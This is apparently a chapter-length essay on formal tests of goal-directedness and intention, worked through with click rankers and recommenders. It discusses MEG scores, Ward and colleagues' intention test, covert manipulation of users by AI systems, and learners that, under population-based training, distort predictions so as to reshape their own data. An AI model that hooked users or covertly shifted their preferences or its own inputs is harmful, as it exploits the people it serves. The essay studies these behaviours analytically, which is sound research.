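MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the same idea in Dennett but compare the goal with chance instead of with a mechanism. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), captures only how much better a given goal predicts the system's choices than random guessing does. Their example is a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The two-post ranker is the same problem with posts in place of directions.

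The observer first writes down a utility function, the quantity that the system is supposed to be maximising. Here it is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The observer then needs to know what a system with that goal would do, and assuming perfect play would be too strict, since a clumsy system can have a goal too. So for every level of success that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) This avoids building in any assumption beyond the goal and the level of success. For a choice between two posts whose click probabilities differ by g, these policies all have the form

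P(show the more clickable post) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βg))

The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the policy tosses a coin. As β grows, it shows the more clickable post more and more reliably, and a negative β makes it avoid that post. The observer picks whichever β best predicts the actual choices, and the score is

MEG = average of ln(probability given to the choice made) − ln(1/2)

The second term is what a coin would have achieved. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

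Suppose the ranker shows the more clickable post 80% of the time. The best β is the one that makes the formula predict 80%, which requires e^(βg) = 4. With a gap of 0.04, β is about 34.7. The score is then

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A fifth of a nat per choice adds up over many choices. If the ranker shows the more clickable post in forty of fifty choices, that record is about 15,000 times more likely on the click hypothesis than on coin-tossing. If the ranker always shows the more clickable post, β goes to infinity, the first two terms go to zero, and the score is ln 2, or 0.69.

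The gap g doesn't appear in the result. If it were 0.4 instead of 0.04, the best β would be 3.47 instead of 34.7, and the predictions and the score would be the same. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. They wanted this property because a utility function has no natural unit. An older method that they adapted lacks it, and would have rated the mouse as more goal-directed towards cheese worth 2 than towards cheese worth 1.

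However, the invariance applies only to rescaling the whole utility function, not to differences in the gap between pairs. Suppose half the pairs have a gap of 0.04 and half a gap of 0.4, and the ranker picks the better post 80% of the time in both. A single β has to fit all the pairs, and it predicts far fewer errors where the gap is larger. The ranker's error rate is the same for both, so its score falls to about 0.12. The lower score seems right, since something that cared about clicks would presumably take more care over the larger gaps.

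MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the score is never negative and that, for a single choice, it never exceeds the logarithm of the number of options. A ranker that picks one post out of fifty can score up to ln 50, or 3.9, so its score isn't directly comparable with that of a two-post ranker. A system gets the maximum score if it always takes the one best option or always takes the one worst, so a ranker that always showed the less clickable of two posts would score 0.69 for clicks. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistency is no accident either, and they note that anyone who dislikes it can make the score negative when the system does worse than chance.

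A system scores zero for any utility it can't affect. If nothing the ranker shows changes tomorrow's weather, its score for sunshine is zero, however sunny it turns out. Its score for clicks is also zero if the two posts in every pair are equally likely to be clicked.

An observer can't calculate the score from the log alone, because it also depends on the click probability of the post that the ranker didn't show. MacDermott and colleagues say that computing MEG requires the ability to run different policies in the system's environment. A platform can do this, but an outsider usually has to guess the missing probability.

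### How cheaply a ranker gets the maximum

A ranker that sorts posts by predicted clicks and shows the top one gets the maximum goal-directedness score for predicted clicks. It would get the same score for alphabetical order if it sorted by title. Almost any sorting program, even one a few lines long, gets the maximum score for the quantity it sorts by. A high score therefore shows that the goal predicts the choices very well, but not that anything more than sorting produces them.

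This follows from using a coin as the alternative hypothesis. "It maximises clicks" fits the ranker's behaviour much better than a coin does, but only as well as "it shows the higher-scored post", the device in the second version of the Orseau calculation. Bennett's requirement that a goal should unify behaviours with no other common description would also exclude the two-post ranker, because "shows the higher-scored post" already describes everything it does.

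McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that the problem extends beyond one easy opponent. They study systems that take inputs and give outputs step by step, possibly with some randomness, and ask which combinations of a goal and beliefs about the surroundings would make each system's behaviour optimal. Every system has at least one such combination, though it may be trivial. A system's behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for some combination exactly when the system is deterministic. For any fixed behaviour, the proof in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), uses an environment in which the slightest deviation from that behaviour makes success impossible. A system that believed it was in that environment and wanted to succeed would behave in exactly that way.

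That construction assigns a ranker that always shows the left-hand post the belief that showing the right-hand one would ruin everything. McGregor and colleagues call the result a no-go theorem "in a sense" and present it as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues' method, since having an optimal goal can't distinguish a special class of systems. The triangle that ran in circles also had a goal that fitted it perfectly, but the method classified it as a device because Orseau and colleagues allowed only four goals, all of them balloons.

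They saw part of the difficulty. For an unrestricted set of hypotheses, they propose priors that halve a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it, so contrived goals start with very little weight. But if the prior also penalises devices for computing time and doesn't penalise agents for planning, nearly everything may look like an agent. They suggest doubling the penalty on the length of a goal's description. That might work, but the classification of a borderline system would then depend on how somebody chose to weigh long goals against slow programs.

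MacDermott and colleagues block the trivial goals differently, by letting the observer exclude the system's own actions from the things it could have goals about. If the goal may concern which post the ranker shows, every deterministic ranker gets the maximum score. If it may only concern what the user does afterwards, a ranker must affect the user consistently to score at all. This sensible restriction rules out alphabetical order as a goal, unless the order of titles happens to correlate with some difference in the user's response. But it doesn't rule out clicks, so the click-sorter still scores 0.69. McGregor and colleagues concede that their own framework lacks a way to say which attributions are more natural or useful than others, which Dennett would want here.

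A score can also understate how goal-directed a system is. A bandit system sometimes explores, so an observer who scores its choices one at a time against tonight's clicks will give it perhaps 0.19, compared with 0.69 for the plain sorter, even though exploring may well bring the bandit more clicks in the end. The observer could correct this by modelling the whole sequence of choices, including what the system learns from each one.

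### Clicks or changed taste

Now suppose that the more clickable post in each pair is also more likely to shift the user's taste. For example, a clip of a quarrel might have a 35% chance of making her more interested in quarrels, compared with 5% for the other post. The observer can use the same steps as before to test the hypothesis that the ranker is trying to shift her taste. The gap is 0.30, so for a ranker that shows the clip 80% of the time, the best β is about 4.6 and the score is again 0.19. A ranker that always shows the clip scores 0.69 both for getting clicks and for shifting taste.

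No amount of this kind of data will distinguish the two utilities. In every pair, the chance of a shift in taste is 7.5 times the chance of a click, minus 0.40, so one utility is a rescaled version of the other and must get the same score. The unsigned score for "protect her taste" is also 0.19, but an observer who adds the minus sign can rule that one out.

MacDermott and colleagues mention a similar case, in which someone suspects that a recommender is trying to influence a user's preferences but doesn't know in which direction. For this they define a version of MEG that tries every utility function over a chosen variable and reports the best score. In the two-post example, the user's taste either shifts or doesn't, so there are only three utility functions to try, which favour the shift, oppose it or are indifferent to it. The best score is 0.19, the same as for clicks. Someone who tested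 only for taste-shifting would therefore find it, even though the ranker's code might contain nothing except a click forecast.

The tie breaks if the taste-shifting post is the less clickable one in a quarter of the pairs. A ranker that always picks the more clickable post still scores 0.69 for clicks, but it now shows the taste-shifting post only 75% of the time, so it scores 0.13 for shifting taste. For a ranker that always picks the taste-shifting post, the two scores are swapped. Observed choices can therefore separate the goals if pursuing them means showing different posts often enough. But the observer must know which posts shift taste, and a log of clicks doesn't record that. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that MEG describes a system only in the conditions where it was measured. They suggest that telling real goals from spurious ones may require interventions on causes, such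 as cutting the link between a post and its effect on taste.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that some uncertainty would remain even if the observer knew the goal. They assume a competent system that maximises a known quantity using an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Someone then considers using it on patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two internal models fit all the data equally well, but one implies success rates of 20% for the first treatment and 80% for the second, while the other implies 80% and 40%. The AI would prefer the second treatment under one model and the first under the other, and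 its past behaviour doesn't show which model it has.

For a ranker, the counterpart to the second drug might be a setting that lets users lock their interests. Even an observer who was sure that the ranker maximised clicks over a month might be unable to predict what it would show people who had switched the setting on. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when the observer can rule out at least one choice. Roughly, the condition is easier to meet if the new situation was already common in training. Hardly anyone's taste stays fixed under an ordinary feed, so the condition would be hard to meet here.

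Arghal and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on inferring rewards from behaviour, say that experiments identify a system's goal when four conditions hold: the situation is fully observable, the system maximises its utility perfectly, it carries its goal over perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments. They doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions. Rankers do better on the fourth, since an engineer can give one any pair of posts and read the scores, but probably do worse on the third, because a network trained on ordinary pairs may give meaningless forecasts for unusual ones.

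### Absent cheese, exact cheese and other mice

Rajcic and Søgaard object to behavioural measures in general and to MEG in particular, mostly by changing the story of the mouse. Some of their objections are stronger than others, and the ranker helps to show which ones matter.

Rajcic and Søgaard first consider a grid with no cheese. Every route is then equally good, so wandering about is indistinguishable from looking for cheese, and they conclude that the definition makes any system goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. For the ranker, the equivalent is a user who has put her phone down, so that neither post can get a click. The score for clicks is zero whatever the ranker shows. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that MacDermott and colleagues prove this, but reply that zero is then also the highest score available, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. The behaviours do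 score equally, but a score of zero means they give no evidence of goal-directedness, whereas a choice between two posts can give up to 0.69 nats.

The objection is partly right. The ranker might go straight back to picking clickable posts when the user picks up her phone, and a score of zero doesn't rule that out. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a system may have a goal even when there is no evidence for it. Dennett has an easier answer, because he asks whether the intentional strategy predicts a system reliably in many circumstances, and a grid without cheese is only one. He would also observe what happens when the cheese is put back.

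A second variant replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the mouse then "affects" its utility depends on how the observer sets up the model. Suppose a user watches until midnight every night, whatever the app shows. The ranker scores zero for her total minutes but may score well for her minutes on the first post. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer changes with the variable, but these are answers to different questions, and it isn't obvious why they should agree.

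Rajcic and Søgaard also complain that such measures can confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. Suppose a ranker always shows the post that it forecasts to be more clickable, and its forecasts put the right post first 80% of the time. It scores 0.19 for actual clicks and 0.69 for forecast clicks. The lower score alone doesn't show whether the ranker is only weakly directed at clicks or forecasts them poorly. One proposed remedy they mention is to measure what a system is capable of and then see how much of that capability it uses. An engineer can do this for a ranker by comparing its choices with its own forecasts, but an outsider who sees only posts and clicks can't.

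Their objection about granularity, that the same behaviour fits both narrow and broad goals, is harder to answer. The ranker's goal could be clicks, clicks from this user, or clicks that aren't accidental taps. Dennett offers a reply in *True Believers*, where a diner asks for baked beans and the waiter asks how many. The question is absurd because the diner's desire was never that exact. To put a desire into words, people often have to make it more precise than it was, and Dennett warns against treating the stated version as the model for all other desires. If human desires are imprecise, it is no special defect in a ranker's goals that nobody can say whether they include accidental taps.

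MacDermott and colleagues can add that the finer distinctions matter only when they predict different choices, and then the scores will differ. They also prove that if a system's choices affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its score for the nearer outcome is at least as high as its score for the distant one. So a ranker that can affect the company's advertising income only through clicks must score at least as high for clicks as for income. The observer therefore needn't trace a feed's effects indefinitely to find evidence of a goal. But a high score for clicks doesn't show whether the ranker's goal is clicks or something that clicks lead to.

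MacDermott and colleagues' own experiments produced a more awkward result for MEG. They tested an optimal policy in a grid with a cliff and made its task easier by widening the goal from one square to four. The policy's MEG score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies do well. But the best score they found by searching over other utility functions stayed high, at 35.4. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true one did.

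A feed could easily have the same problem. Suppose a ranker picks one post from fifty, twenty-five of them tie for most clickable, and the code breaks ties by showing the newest. Its score for clicks is ln 50 − ln 25, or 0.69. Its score for "clicks on the newest of the most clickable posts" is 3.9. The engineers wanted clicks and gave the tie-break no thought, but the goal that includes it scores much higher. A penalty on complicated goals, which MacDermott and colleagues mention as an option, would help, but someone must again decide how large it should be. Rajcic and Søgaard seem to be largely right about MEG on the question of granularity, even if Dennett can accept the imprecision.

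Their last case puts two mice in the grid, both able to smell the cheese and respond to what the other does. A causal diagram for a single agent treats everything else as chance, and if the mice's decisions depend on each other, the arrows form a loop, which isn't allowed in such diagrams. Game theory offers ways to handle this, but they require assumptions about whether the mice cooperate or compete, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Even when one mouse moves first, the other has to work out whether a step away from the cheese is a bluff or a mistake caused by a poor sense of smell.

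People adapt to the ranker. Those who post write what it rewards, and some users avoid clicking on quarrels so that the app will stop showing them. Dennett could point out that people deal with this kind of mutual adaptation every day. He asks what would happen if each Oxford college could grant degrees whenever it liked, and notes how easily anyone can think of the reasons people would then have for giving other people reasons. This is a fair defence of the intentional stance, but it produces a verbal forecast rather than a score in nats.

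MacDermott and colleagues could reply that a short enough measurement avoids the loop. During one evening, the habits of posters and users hardly change, so the observer can treat the click probabilities as fixed and the score of 0.19 is valid. Over a year, posters adapt to the ranker and engineers retrain it on the results, so the ranker partly causes the click probabilities on which its score depends. But claims that a feed is reshaping its users' taste usually concern a period closer to a year.

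## A recommender that can please or hook its user, and the test of what it aims at

If the same posts both draw clicks and shift a user's taste, an observer can't tell from the posts a ranker showed which effect it aims at. The observer can learn more by changing the posts' effects and checking whether the ranker's choices change too. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases a definition of intention on this idea and illustrates it with a very small recommender.

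Its user prefers either comedy or drama, with equal probability. The system knows which from her past viewing, and it can show her comedy, drama or something addictive. She watches if the item matches her preference or is addictive, and otherwise she doesn't. The system scores 1 if she watches and 0 if she doesn't. (The example is adapted from *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, which simulated a larger recommender.)

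A helpful policy, which always matches the user's preference, and a manipulative policy, which always shows addictive content, both score 1, so the score doesn't favour pleasing the user over hooking her. Ward and colleagues list only these two policies as optimal, but a policy that pleases the comedy lovers and hooks the drama lovers also scores 1, and so does the reverse. Showing comedy every time scores 0.5 on average.

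### Guaranteeing the outcome

An agent intended to cause an outcome if a different action would have been just as good had it guaranteed the same outcome. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, because he would still want the money, so the loss of the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

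The idea goes back to *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which discusses two trolley cases. In the first, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. The bystander would still pull the lever if it made no difference to the man's fate, so the man's death is a side-effect. In the second, the side track loops back to the main one, and only hitting the man stops the trolley before it reaches the five. If the lever had no effect on whether the trolley hit him, pulling it would save nobody, so hitting him is a means. People typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in the loop case.

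If the recommender shows addictive content, the test compares that choice with showing comedy every time. Comedy scores 0.5 because the drama lovers don't watch it. If they were certain to watch anyway, comedy would score 1, the same as the addictive content. By this test, the recommender intended to get the user to watch.

But the result depends on which alternative policy the test uses for comparison. The helpful policy is already as good as the addictive one even when no outcome is guaranteed, so against that alternative the test finds no intended outcome. Watch time explains why the system shows addictive content instead of endless comedy, but nothing in this example's score can explain why it hooks the user instead of pleasing her. An accident of training might have determined that.

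### The formal version

People often act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, wants to look good to her friends and wants the tax deduction, and she wouldn't give for any one of these alone. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, which is a side effect. Ward and colleagues therefore guarantee several outcomes together, but they require the set to be as small as possible, which excludes the mailing list.

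An outcome can also happen regardless of what the agent does. When the user falls asleep with the app running, for example, the system gets its score whatever it shows. The definition therefore guarantees outcomes only in particular settings, and in as few as possible. A setting fixes all the chance facts of the situation.

Let π be the policy the system follows, π̂ an alternative it could have followed, and U the score. The system intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if there is a set of outcomes Y that includes it, and a collection of settings W that includes the given one, such that

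expected U under π ≤ expected U under π̂, with Y fixed in W at the values π would produce

and no smaller Y or W satisfies the inequality.

For the addictive policy, the left side is 1. If the alternative is always-comedy, the right side is 0.5 when Y is empty and 1 when Y fixes watching for the drama lovers. Y doesn't need to fix watching for the comedy lovers, because they watch comedy anyway. So relative to always-comedy, the system intended to make the drama lovers watch. Relative to always-drama, it intended to make the comedy lovers watch.

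The system never intends a sleeping user's "watching", because it can't influence it. Ward and colleagues point out that Halpern's definition of intending to bring about an outcome gets this case backwards, because it requires the outcome to be the best one possible under the policy. If the system's highest score came from a sleeping user, the definition would count only her watching as intended.

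Other formal accounts of intention rely on goals that persist over time. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that no definition of intention is generally accepted, and it cites a well-known textbook on multi-agent systems that describes trying to find one as the road to hell.

### When a habit is a means

Ward and colleagues' example covers one evening and has no variable for a habit. Suppose there is a second evening, and addictive content tonight leaves the user with a habit, while comedy and drama don't. She is certain to watch tomorrow if she has the habit and has a 50% chance of watching otherwise. The table gives her chances of watching under each policy.

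| Policy tonight | Tonight | Tomorrow | Tomorrow, if the habit is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addictive content | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whatever she prefers | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always comedy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the system's score counts only tonight's viewing, the habit is a side-effect, because it comes too late to affect that score. Guaranteeing the habit under another policy would not change that policy's score. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that a system can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through the outcome, to its score.

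If the score counts both evenings equally, the addictive policy earns 2 and the helpful one 1.5. Guarantee the habit, and the helpful policy also earns 2. The habit is now exactly what the system gains by hooking the user instead of pleasing her, so the test counts it as intended, as a means to tomorrow's viewing. (Strictly, it is intended only in the settings where she would otherwise have stayed away tomorrow, since in the rest it changes nothing.)

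Compared with the always-comedy policy, which earns 1, the habit is only part of the reason. Guaranteeing either the habit or tonight's viewing raises that policy's total to 1.5, and only guaranteeing both raises it to 2. The test therefore counts both as intended, like Alice's reasons for giving.

A longer horizon alone doesn't make the habit a means, though. If the user would watch tomorrow with or without the habit, the helpful policy earns 2, the same as the habit-forming one, so the habit can't explain why one was chosen over the other.

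Classing the habit as a side-effect doesn't excuse whoever built the system. The test captures what lawyers call direct intent, which requires that the agent wanted the outcome. Indirect intent also includes the near-certain side-effects of what someone wanted. A person who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it commits murder even if they don't want anyone to die.

### From an incentive to a strategy

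The path rule for intention is also the rule Everitt and colleagues use to find what they call instrumental control incentives in a causal influence diagram. *Incentives from a causal perspective* explains that these incentives cover the variables an agent is both able and willing to control. In its example, Mr Jones would like to control the weather for the sake of his grass, but his decisions don't affect it, so he has no such incentive. An older definition included events that an agent can't feasibly bring about, and *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* criticises it for overstating the incentives that shape behaviour.

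An instrumental control incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, the expected score changes when one variable is set to the value that some other decision would have given it. This change affects whatever depends on the variable, but the original decision's other effects stay the same. In the two-evening example, the only optimal policy is to show addictive content, which earns 2. Without the habit, as if the user had seen a comedy, the total falls to 1.5, so the system has an incentive to control the habit.

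This incentive belongs to the task, whatever system is doing it. Suppose a recommender follows the helpful policy in the two-evening example, perhaps because it never tried addictive content during training. The incentive is still there, but this recommender creates no habit, and by the test, the only outcome it intends is that she watches tonight. Two systems can therefore face the same diagram, with the same numbers, even if only one of them intends to hook the user.

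A diagram without numbers is even weaker evidence. Ward and colleagues prove that for any diagram with a suitable path, some choice of numbers makes the outcome in the middle of the path intended, but with other numbers it isn't intended, for example if the user would watch tomorrow regardless.

Carroll and colleagues draw the same distinction in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They call a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person, and does so intentionally and covertly. An incentive alone is therefore only a reason to look more closely. They treat harm as a separate question. A recommender trained on both evenings has an incentive to create the habit, but it would come close to meeting the definition only if it showed addictive content because of the habit that content would create. If the app plainly warned her that the clip would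 leave her wanting more tomorrow, its influence would be hard to call covert, although she might get hooked anyway.

Ward and colleagues object that "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive" is imprecise, and they offer their test as a way to make it precise. The test helps with intent, at least when researchers can specify the alternatives, but it doesn't address covertness. Carroll and colleagues conclude that, without an agreed definition of manipulation or reliable ways to measure it, nobody can rule out that systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it.

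### Testing behaviour alone

The formal test uses the agent's own beliefs about causes. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, a man named Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. On the way, Louis loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend this death because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

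What a ranker believes is much less clear. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) compares reinforcement learners that have no model of the world, only learned tendencies to act, with a legal definition of intent. Under that definition, someone intends an outcome if she wants it, believes her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A reward can plausibly stand in for wanting, and training makes rewarded actions more likely. But the paper concedes that "belief" may be too strong a word for a system with no model of what its actions lead to.

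Ward and colleagues therefore add a version of the test that needs only behaviour. An experimenter guarantees the outcome, lets the system adjust, and sees whether its policy changes. If it does, the system intended the outcome. They prove that this agrees with the belief-based version under two assumptions. The system must be robustly optimal, meaning it would find the best policy after any change to its surroundings. It must also depart from the alternative policy only when this earns strictly more. Without the second assumption the experimenter could miss an intention, because guaranteeing the outcome only makes the alternative as good as the original policy, and an indifferent system may keep the original.

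Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural test to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs rightwards past obstacles to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When a coin appeared directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level. Its behaviour didn't change when the coin was almost guaranteed, so by this test it didn't intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when a coin appeared in front of it, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin. Ward and colleagues note that they didn't check every combination of outcomes, so the first result shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason by itself.

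They also tested the language model GPT-4. When a user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests the model intended its first answer to get the user to seek help. In another trial, they told the model to make the user say "banana". It gave hints about yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and continued when the user mentioned an apple.

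GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that she already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that the model had intended to teach her to make explosives, since it changed course once she had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what it was translating until the added sentence named it, in which case it never intended to teach her. They also suggest that the word "C-4" may have shifted its priorities from being helpful to avoiding harm, in which case it perhaps did intend to. Under either explanation, the added sentence gave the model new information, although the experimenters had meant it only to guarantee an outcome.

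The same mistake would be easy to make with a ranker. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a ranker that only predicts tonight's clicks intends to create a habit. She compares its choices for an ordinary user with its choices for a user who already has the habit. The second user's history is full of addictive clips, so the ranker predicts more clicks on such clips and shows more of them. Because the ranker's choices differ, the naive test would count the habit as intended. A better experiment would leave both users' histories unchanged, make the habit form tomorrow whatever the ranker shows tonight, and give the ranker a chance to learn that its choices don't affect whether the habit forms. This is feasible with simulated users and nearly impossible with real ones.

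### Where the adaptation happens

The behavioural test is based on the work of Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse has time to learn this, it goes left. If the ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way more than half the time, the mouse does best to step away from the cheese.

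The setup also distinguishes means from ends. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only for the sake of the cheese. An experimenter could run the same test on a recommender by making tomorrow's viewing independent of the user's habit, then making the habit easier or harder to form. A system that had cultivated the habit for the sake of tomorrow's viewing would no longer respond to changes in how easily the habit forms.

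Suppose a recommender has settled on addictive content, but that content then stops holding anyone's attention and users watch only what matches their taste. If engineers have stopped training the recommender, it keeps showing the same content and its score falls from 1 to 0. By Kenton and colleagues' definition it isn't an agent, unless training has enabled it to detect from a user's recent history that a kind of clip no longer holds that user's attention.

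A recommender that retrains every night can adapt within days if its log contains the data it needs. If it has shown only addictive clips, it can learn from the log that they now fail, but not that a comedy would have worked. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a similar problem. A system that underestimates a user's interest in some category rarely shows it to her, so it gets little data that could correct the estimate. Temporarily showing her more of the category can break the pattern, but the change lasts only if the next update uses her responses.

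Nightly retraining can make a recommender adapt to changes in how habits form, even though no update trades off viewing tonight against viewing tomorrow. Suppose users with the habit watch an addictive clip 90% of the time, users without it watch 50% of the time, and all users watch a clip that matches their taste 70% of the time. The model can't distinguish users with the habit from those without it, so it ranks clips by their average across both groups. If three-quarters of users have the habit, addictive clips average 80% and rank first. If the clips then stop creating habits and the share of users with one falls to a quarter, the average drops to 60%, and the next version of the model ranks matching clips first.

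The retrained system seems to pass Kenton and colleagues' test with respect to the habit, because changing what the clips do to people changed its policy. Under Ward and colleagues' test, applied to a single evening's choice, the habit is still a side effect. The second answer seems closer to what people mean by a strategy, since the model would have made the same switch if a new television series had drawn people away from the habit. But the first answer better predicts what the feed will do over a year.

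A company can adapt to problems that retraining doesn't correct. Suppose hooked users start to quit the app after three months. People who have left generate no log entries, so a model trained on responses to individual clips may never adjust to their departure. Staff who look at quarterly subscriber numbers might notice it, and they can rewrite the model's objective.

| What changes | Frozen ranker | Ranker retrained nightly | Ranker and company |
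|---|---|---|---|
| Addictive clips stop holding attention | usually no change | adapts in days, if the log includes alternatives | adapts |
| Addictive clips stop forming habits | no change | may adapt over weeks | adapts, if someone notices |
| Hooked users quit after three months | no change | probably no change | adapts after a quarter or more, if someone notices |

If researchers draw the boundary around the company, they can also apply Ward and colleagues' test to the company's reasons. They would ask whether people there would still have told the model to maximise watch time if subscriptions had guaranteed the same income. If those people would have been just as happy with another objective, watch time was a means to income. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) assesses intent at this level, treating an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's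 architecture. The evidence is then in memos and meetings, and the trained network might contain no trace of it.

Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they think it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. They also acknowledge that their labels depend on which variables the researcher includes. Watch time appears as the system's ultimate goal if the researcher's model leaves out the company's income, but it can become a means to income if the model includes it. Abel and colleagues quote that admission to support their view that agency depends on the observer's frame. MacDermott and colleagues object that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer and requires someone to label by hand, beforehand, which variables are events and which are the rules behind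 them.

Drawing the boundary too narrowly can mislead. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a reinforcement learner built from a critic, which forecasts the reward of each action, and an actor, which takes the action with the best forecast. The critic's objective is accuracy, so a diagram that treats the critic as the only agent shows no incentive to influence the world, even though the critic and actor together do influence it. An analysis of X's Phoenix network that left out its scorer would have the same problem.

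A boundary can also be too wide. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, but a rock together with a plumber who picks rocks to fit pipes would pass the test, even though only the plumber adapts. With boundaries that wide, nearly anything people maintain would be part of an agent.

Even so, the dependence on boundaries is mostly not a defect. "Would this network change its choices tonight?" and "Would this company's feed be different by the summer?" are different questions, and it would be odd if they always had the same answer. The plumber's case suggests a sensible rule, which is to specify the change and the time allowed, then look for the smallest system that would still adapt. This is similar to Ward and colleagues' insistence on the smallest set of outcomes. If addictive clips stopped working and a week were allowed, that system would be the ranker together with its log and its nightly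 retraining, and no one at the company would need to do anything.

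## A click predictor that changes its audience when the training loop selects for it

A ranker that retrains every night can adapt to its own effects on people, even though each update only fits its forecasts to a log. This effect can become much stronger if training also makes models compete. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes an early experiment that trained simple learners to do well only on the current step, then added a procedure that copied the best performers over the worst. The measure of performance stayed the same, but many of the surviving learners now did worse on the current step in a way that made later steps easier.

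### Two ways to become more accurate

A recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can score better by learning more about its users, or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the second route auto-induced distributional shift, a change in the data a system receives that is caused by the system's own behaviour. Snow also changes the data received by a crash predictor trained in summer, but that shift is not auto-induced because the predictor didn't cause the snow.

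A feed can shift its data by changing what people like or which people use it. A news site that promotes inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away and keep the ones who reliably click on such stories. The click predictor then becomes more accurate, even though no reader's preferences have changed. Such shifts aren't always bad. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to make its own predictions false by helping people avoid collisions.

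Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise measured performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner that, with enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden from one that wouldn't. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For example, an incentive to drive away unpredictable users is present whenever some types of user are easier to predict than others. It is hidden from a model whose training doesn't depend on which users come back, but a different training method might reveal it. Even then, the model might not pursue it, because working out which articles drive people away could be too hard.

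A causal influence diagram can show that an incentive is present, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a training method reveals that incentive to the learner. (Training on a long-run total reveals such incentives by design.) Krueger and colleagues built two environments, which they call unit tests, so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### A worse guess that makes the next one easier

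The first test is a prediction task with no inputs. At every step the learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error, so the best guess for both is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step.

Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Guessing zero for both gives an average loss of 2 per step. A learner that keeps guessing just over 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to its average loss on that number but has zero loss on the other, so its average total loss is about 1.25 per step.

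Plain gradient descent doesn't find this trick. It moves each guess in the direction that would have reduced the loss on the current step, which is towards zero for a number that averages zero. The high guess reduces the loss on the other number one step later, but no gradient runs from that loss back to the guess.

Population-based training adds an outer loop. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and compares them after a fixed number of steps. It then overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including everything they have learned, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. A learner whose guess happens to be above 0.5 at the comparison will tend to have a lower loss than the others, so it is more likely to be copied. Gradient descent pulls the copies' guesses back towards zero, but the next comparison favours the copies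 that haven't reached it yet. Selection may also favour low learning rates, because a learner that updates slowly keeps a guess above 0.5 for longer.

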